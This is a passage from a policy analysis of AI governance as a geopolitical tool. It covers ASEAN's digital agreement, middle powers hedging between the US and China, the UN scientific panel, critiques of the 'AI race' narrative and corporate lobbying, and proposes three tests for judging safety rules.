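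JETRO reports that DEFA protects companies from having to disclose their source code, with exceptions for national security. This protection may affect AI safety more than any clause that mentions AI. It reassures foreign investors, but it could also give a developer grounds to withhold its code from a regulator investigating why a medical system kept making the same mistake. ASEAN and China have agreed only to start discussing source code within two years of their upgrade taking effect.

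DEFA could still lead to stronger rules because it lets members that are ready go ahead while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that the region would not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. Singapore and Malaysia might accept each other's AI tests, for example, and invite Vietnam to join once it had people to run them. But the countries that join last, usually the poorest, would have to join under rules already written. The Lowy Institute recommends a regional review of how members apply ASEAN's principles, along with money and technical support for national AI offices. Such support would let poorer members take part earlier.

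### Bargaining with both powers

Some countries can also bargain for themselves. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technology and diplomatic freedom to work with both the United States and China. The paper argues that governments have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. Neither power readily trusts the other's checks, so a country that both trust could gain influence by running them or by translating between the two sets of rules.

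South Korea is an example of delay and hedging. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for security. After the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.

Delaying a choice between rival AI systems works like insurance. Suppose a ministry must choose between an American and a Chinese system, and has a 50% chance of picking one it later has to replace at a cost of 60. Committing now has an expected cost of 30. Running both systems costs an extra 10 a year, so waiting is better if the ministry will know which to choose after two years, at a cost of 20, but worse if it takes four years, at a cost of 40. Delay therefore becomes less attractive the longer the rivalry lasts.

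Singapore practises what Tran calls selective alignment, cooperating with different partners on different subjects. Its undersea cables, data centres and trusted regulators make it useful to all of them. Its strengths are mostly in software and services, so it can change partners more easily than a country with chip factories could. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

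These examples show skilful diplomacy, but not yet much power over either rival. None of the three cases shows Washington or Beijing accepting a swing state's judgment of the other's AI. Tran counts South Korea's top-tier status under an American rule on AI exports as a success, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. Seoul gained time, but the administration also replaced the open-ended waivers for the Korean factories with yearly approvals. Tran avoids claiming that the three governments planned these strategies or that their position in trade and technology networks directly gives them leverage. She also notes that her study leaves out Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates.

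Events since then suggest that the three countries have less freedom than the term "swing state" implies. All three have joined Pax Silica, and they signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Within days, Washington required additional licences for AI chips going to Singapore, so joining the coalition did not earn full trust.

Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that middle powers are in a weak position because every strategy open to them depends on compute and advanced models that none of them controls. This is true of most countries but too strong for South Korea, which makes memory chips that AI data centres need. He expects neutrality to be easiest if both powers treat AI as something to sell, like oil, because a country with money can then buy from either. If both treat it as a weapon, a middle power has to choose a patron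 and prove that it can protect secrets. Neutrality is hardest if the United States restricts its best models while China offers cheaper ones to everyone, because a country that chooses the cheaper models may regret it if the restricted ones become essential. Washington's actions in 2026 fit parts of this last case, although it also promotes American AI exports.

Leicht argues that low-income countries have the least leverage. Malawi, for instance, cannot use one supplier's offer to get a better one from another if neither much needs its business. Such countries have more influence as a group, and Turbov thinks regional bodies gain power by hosting the talks. ASEAN, for example, has worked with the United States on technical standards, discussed China's governance initiative with Beijing and agreed with India to build digital skills, without adopting anyone's model. A regional body that hosts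 talks can put its members' concerns on the agenda, but it cannot make suppliers lower their prices.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

Only the United Nations gives nearly every country a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

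The panel's job is to produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks that informs governments without telling them what to do. The report is most useful to ministries with few staff and no AI laboratory, because they would otherwise have to rely on what companies and rival powers tell them. But the panel summarises existing research and cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so it will know little about dangers that companies do not disclose.

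The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. It had no power to adopt binding rules or fund anything, and the resolution that created it calls only for the chairs to summarize the discussion. Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in their written submissions, which were probably more informative. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

A coalition that wanted poorer countries to adopt its safety rules could offer them computing time, training and the results of its safety tests in exchange. Countries without frontier laboratories cannot reduce the risk of an accident in one, but they can refuse to host data centres for developers who want to avoid the rules. They can also report how models fail in languages and clinics that no test in London or San Francisco covers. A hospital in Malawi can report such failures only if its staff can recognise them, so training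 would help the coalition as well as the hospital.

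## What are the objections to using AI governance as a geopolitical tool?

Critics argue that a government weakens AI safety rules when it uses them to gain an advantage over a rival. They say the rival stops believing the government's warnings, officials make more decisions in secret, and companies find it easier to get the laws they want. Some critics add that talk of rivalry speeds up the AI race. There is good evidence of mistrust and corporate lobbying, but much less evidence that American talk of rivalry has pushed China into a race.

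### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They warned that competitors might neglect safety and governance or come closer to conflict, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation instead.

Talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling through what political scientists call a security dilemma. One government announces a race, spends more on AI and drops rules that might slow its companies. Its rival cannot tell whether these steps are defensive, so it does the same, and the first government takes the response as proof that it was right. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call this belief in a race a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that comes true because people act on it.

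The Cold War rivalry was real, but a mistaken belief about who was ahead similarly helped to make the arms build-up larger. In 1960 American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The following year, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up.

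Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to a critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

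Chinese policy gives this view some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that China's AI Plus plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and that Beijing has not pooled the country's compute in one project. But China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government also promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing is therefore competing for leadership in AI, though perhaps with a different goal from Washington's.

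The critics' two claims are also in tension. If American talk creates a race, and Americans have talked this way since 2017, China should be racing by now. Rendall and colleagues think China probably isn't racing, and they doubt that Washington has raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. They argue that the talk could still provoke China later. That may be true, but it is a prediction, as is Tegmark's warning that China would respond to a democratic coalition by racing.

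The effect on American policy is easier to see. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether AI needed to slow down or face tighter regulation, he said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). There is also one account of an effect inside China. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark does not establish a trend, but the harm it describes is plausible and would not show up in budgets or chip orders.

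Talk of an AI race goes back years and extends beyond companies and politicians, and some of its critics work on defence. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative misjudged the dangers of AI and created new ones.

### Warnings that also serve the speaker

A rival has good reason to doubt a warning from a state that would gain from being believed. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that very large training runs are dangerous, and Washington then proposes a worldwide limit on them. The official believes Washington would propose this 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, because the limit would also hold China back. By Bayes' rule, the proposal should raise the official's estimate of the chance of danger only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%.

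If the proposal would also close several American data centres, Washington might make it 60% of the time when the danger is real but only 10% of the time when it is not. The same official should then put the chance of danger at 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. A proposal that harms its author's own interests is more convincing because the author has less reason to make it dishonestly.

Chinese commentators have applied this suspicion to American debates over AI safety. In September 2026, as Americans argued over whether to slow AI down, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts thought both positions were meant to contain China and preserve American dominance. If they see both slowing down and speeding up as containment, no American policy on the pace of AI could convince them of good faith.

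Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, took the story from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The report is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants readers to think than of what Chinese officials believe. After all, China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with the United States that same month.

American officials have made it easier to suspect that by "AI safety" they mean American control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the AI talks with China, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. A reader in Beijing could fairly interpret his words that way.

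A government's warning about AI can be true even if it serves that government's interests. To convince a sceptical rival, the government can publish a test that the rival can repeat, since the result does not depend on anyone's motives. It can also share useful safety research freely. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent this. They think sharing would also signal a wish to avoid a race, as when the United States told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use.

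### Decisions that leave public view

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to a country's survival, which helps leaders justify measures the public might otherwise reject. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing on the “AI Cold War” and found that the comparison resulted largely from securitisation. Officials and commentators treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

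One objection is that using AI governance as a geopolitical tool lets security officials decide how much risk the public should bear, often without explaining their reasons. When a civilian regulator proposes a rule, companies, scientists and patients' groups can usually read the draft and object. Anthropic, however, learned of the June 2026 order against its newest models from a private letter, and at first received only spoken evidence for it. The American framework for testing frontier models also uses classified benchmarks, so the public cannot check whether a model passed a sensible test.

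Security officials may also accept more risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Arbel and Tokson. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth may be right about some military systems, but the balance of risks depends on the system. Slow adoption of a system for sorting spare parts does an army little harm, while a misaligned system that selects targets could kill the wrong people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls the weakening of risk thresholds a self-fulfilling prophecy.

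Secrecy is sometimes necessary. If a test shows exactly how a model helped someone make a virus, publishing the full record would help others make it too. A government can still publish the standard and the result while keeping the method secret. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published how often the Astra models broke into its simulated network and at what cost. Legislators and judges with security clearance can examine the rest.

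Treating AI as a security matter has also produced some oversight that might not otherwise exist. The Trump administration rejects most AI regulation, but it set up testing before release because it worried about cyberattacks. Critics who want AI treated as an ordinary product would have to explain how they would have persuaded this administration to test anything. However, a government that tests only for national security threats may miss a model that gives patients dangerous advice or discriminates against loan applicants.

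Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate harder, though in October 2026 they did not yet see secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. Companies still publish a good deal about their models, and outside evaluators test some of them. The loss of public scrutiny is therefore limited, and governments can still reverse much of it.

### How companies use the China argument

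American technology companies have used competition with China to resist regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that if it restricted innovations such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer gives several later examples:

- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
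- In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that state AI laws would help China to "surge ahead".

To win business, the defence companies Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to buy AI, so these figures don't prove that lobbying caused the increase.

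The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls the AI arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. Governments go along with it, according to Reis (2025) in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, because a state that relies on a company for power abroad has less reason to restrict it at home. The United States, for instance, gained so much surveillance power from private internet companies that it preferred to use them rather than regulate the internet with other countries. Reis doubts that governance alone can overcome this incentive and suggests that AI workers pressure their employers from within.

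Companies do not all want the same policy, however. Anthropic cites the danger from China when it asks for tighter chip export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lobbyists can use rivalry with China to argue for or against controls, so citing it should carry little weight unless they also explain how the policy would affect China.

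The China argument does not always stop regulation, either. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the main reason he gave was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Lobbyists have probably delayed and weakened American rules, as Abiri also argues, but have not prevented them.

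Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that helped shape American thinking on chip controls. The article discloses the funding and criticises some of the people and ideas its funder supported, which makes it more credible on this point.

### The Fudan analysis of Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful test of this objection because it asks for more regulation. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that the company's safety proposals also serve its commercial and political interests. The two researchers published it on 15 June, four days after Dario Amodei's essay and three days after the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

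They make three commercial arguments. First, Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe and its record of supporting safety laws may reassure investors before it sells shares to the public. Second, Anthropic already pays for extensive testing, so a law requiring it of everyone would cost Anthropic little and its smaller competitors a great deal. Third, when the government questioned the safety of Fable 5, Anthropic called the problem narrow and pointed out that other models had the same ability. Yao and Guo see this as evidence that companies find it hard to balance their safety duties against their reputations.

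Yao and Guo's political argument is that Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration. He proposed a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls, and he wanted to ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Yao and Guo reply that such weapons are dangerous in any country, so a proposal concerned with all of humanity would not limit the ban to the United States. They add that closeness to the state did not protect Anthropic, which had to switch off both models for customers everywhere.

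The point about domestic weapons is strong, because Amodei's proposal would leave people outside the United States with less protection. But Anthropic had already gone further in its own business by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons at all, and it lost government work as a result. Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls after the administration had loosened them, and for the government to have the power to block models, which the administration had not sought. These positions make it seem unlikely that he was trying to please the White House.

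Yao and Guo's claim that mandatory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers is weaker. The detailed rules that Anthropic published alongside the essay would exempt almost every university and start-up, because the thresholds for AI revenue and research spending are high. The rules could still discourage a company about to cross a threshold, and they could help Anthropic if customers treat an official test as proof of quality.

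Yao and Guo also write from a competing state, at Fudan, a Chinese public university. Their conclusion suits the Chinese government, which opposes American export controls and "exclusive groups". They do not consider how Chinese developers would gain if those controls ended, or whether China's own proposals serve Chinese companies. But most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's public statements, which readers can check, and American critics have made similar complaints. Dismissing their analysis because of their nationality would be no more justified than dismissing Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons because of its share sale.

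### What exclusion costs

A country that shuts a rival out of its institutions may also lose information about accidents. Suppose investigators need to see five similar failures before they recognise a fault that affects AI agents in both China and the United States. If the two countries share reports, they can find the fault after five failures in total. If they do not, each country needs to see five failures of its own, which makes ten in total before both find the fault.

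Good technical contacts help rivals share such information in aviation, but a government can still withhold an embarrassing result. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators helped to read its flight recorders. Three years later, Chinese authorities had still not published a full explanation.

Engineered viruses cross a coalition's borders, as Ryan argues, so warnings about them need to cross those borders too. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so its officials take no part in deciding how members test models. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step.

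Exclusion can also split technical standards. If countries define an AI incident differently, for instance, nobody can combine their incident counts. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that fragmented standards make it harder to deal with jailbreaks and poor human oversight. Tran attributes the fragmentation partly to the arms-race narrative and partly to the speed of AI development, the dominance of private companies and conflicting security priorities.

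Scott's main example is that the American chip controls of 2022 led the European Union to pass its Chips Act, which left companies with overlapping export rules. But the European Commission proposed the act in February 2022, eight months before the American controls, and the act mainly subsidises chip production. The European Union and the United States are also allies and still regulate AI differently, so standards would differ even without rivalry.

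A coalition can deny a rival chips and still share information with it. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel while American chip controls were in force. But a government under such controls may be less willing to admit an accident, because the admission could reveal a weakness or give its rival an argument for stricter controls. A narrow agreement to exchange incident reports would reduce this problem if both sides promised not to use the reports to justify sanctions.

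### The case for competing over rules

People who defend competition over AI rules can accept all of these drawbacks. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, would reply that rules have always reflected power, and that a self-interested rule may still protect people. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is plainly unequal because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it and had selfish reasons for writing it that way. Nearly every country has joined it anyway, and most have never built a bomb.

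A government that refuses to compete may also leave rule-making to others. China has its own international organisation and standards committees, and it offers training places to foreign officials. Its standards treat some statements about Taiwan as safety failures. If democracies stopped promoting their own tests because doing so looked like rivalry, a small country might adopt the Chinese ones by default, and its citizens' chatbots could then refuse to discuss Taiwan's elections. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Verity Harding criticises the arms-race framing because she thinks it encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain, but she still calls competition between nations inevitable.

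Competition may make even more sense if war is a serious possibility. Leicht writes that strict controls on frontier AI are reasonable for a country seriously preparing for a war fought with AI weapons. Such a country would not want a rival to get the technology through a third country's data centres, even if the controls offended the third country. The argument depends on how likely such a war is, and strict controls could make it more likely by convincing the rival that it has little left to lose from fighting.

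Finally, rivalry can lead governments and companies to invest in safety. Governments spend money on rivalry that they would not spend on general welfare, and companies compete on reliability as well as speed. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, Thorbecke (2026) argued in December that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor concern as the race accelerated. The internet and GPS, which Scott presents as products of global collaboration, both began as American military projects. They are at least as good evidence for the benefits of rivalry, since it motivated their funding before the rest of the world shared the benefits.

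The argument against leaving the rules to others is the strongest of these, but it does not support current American policy. It is a reason to write good rules and persuade other countries to adopt them, whereas the United States rejects common binding rules altogether. Arbel and Tokson, who accept that an American lead has some value, suggest that the United States should compete to offer the safest and most reliable AI. A hospital in Brazil might choose an American model for that reason and benefit without anyone in China having to lose.

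The argument about safety spending holds only for some dangers. Customers notice when a model makes mistakes or leaks their data, so competing companies have a reason to fix these faults. But customers don't choose a chatbot because it is slightly less likely to help a stranger start a pandemic. Competition will therefore probably do little to prevent rare catastrophes, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity between competitors makes them more likely.

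### Three tests for a safety rule

Most measures combine safety with rivalry, so it helps to ask three questions about each one:

1. **Does it bind the sponsor's own firms?** A government that believes in a danger should be willing to accept some cost at home.
2. **Can an outsider join by complying?** If the aim is safer behaviour, a country or company that behaves safely should be able to escape the penalty.
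3. **Would the sponsor keep it if the rival disappeared?** A virus made with a model's help would be just as deadly in a world without China.

The third question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe that world. A measure's history and officials' stated reasons for it provide some evidence. The table applies the questions to American chip export controls, the testing duty in the EU's AI Act, and Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain pact.

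| Measure | Binds the sponsor's firms | Open to outsiders who comply | Would survive without the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chip sellers, but not AI developers | Not by making AI safer | Only in part |
| AI Act testing duty | Yes, if they build the largest models | Yes | Yes |
| Pax Silica | No binding duties | Many can join, but there is no safety standard to meet | Partly |

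The design and history of chip export controls suggest that they are driven mainly by rivalry with China. The controls do restrict an American company, since they reduce Nvidia's sales. But an American AI developer can buy as many chips as it can afford without first passing a safety test. A Chinese buyer can qualify for an H200 by promising not to use it for military purposes, but no amount of safety testing would qualify it for Nvidia's best chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials were at first concerned with the misuse of advanced AI in general, in 2021 and 2022, but narrowed their concern to China before they introduced the controls. Without China, Washington would probably still refuse to sell such chips to North Korea, but it would have little need for rules on data centres in Malaysia.

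**The AI Act's testing duty** is least open to these objections. It applies to European and foreign developers alike, any company can comply, and the European Union adopted it to protect people in Europe rather than to defeat a rival. But most of the developers it covers are American, so a critic in Washington could argue that Europe finds it easy to regulate an industry it mostly lacks. The European Union could answer by enforcing the rules just as strictly against Mistral, its best-known developer.

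The American testing framework is a less clear case. It is voluntary on paper, but companies have learned that the government may restrict a model if they do not take part. Officials worry about criminals as well as foreign governments, so they would have some reason to keep the tests even if China disappeared. But the National Security Agency, which runs the classified benchmarks, also spies on other countries, so a foreign developer might reasonably fear that the agency would learn how to exploit its model instead of how to fix it.

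Pax Silica has admitted many countries without asking any of them to make AI safer. A draft letter threatened members of China's organisation with exclusion, which shows that loyalty may count for more than conduct. Some of Pax Silica's work would make sense even without a rival. A second source of minerals is useful after an earthquake, and the war with Iran interrupted shipping that had nothing to do with China. Without a rival, however, members would have less reason to insist on "trusted" suppliers.

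A measure can fail these tests and still reduce danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fails the first test because it lets its most powerful members keep their nuclear weapons. Chip controls may likewise delay a dangerous Chinese model even if Washington adopted them only to stay ahead. China's security assessments do well on the tests, since they bind Chinese companies and would probably survive without an American rival, but much of what they check is political content.

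The tests are more useful for predicting whether other countries will trust a measure and for identifying which part of it a government could change. With chip controls, the United States could require safety tests for any developer that trains a model on a very large number of advanced chips, including American companies. It could also let foreign buyers earn access to chips by passing the same tests, much as Belfield proposes. Chinese officials might then believe that the tests were about safety, because the United States would be giving up some of its advantage over China.
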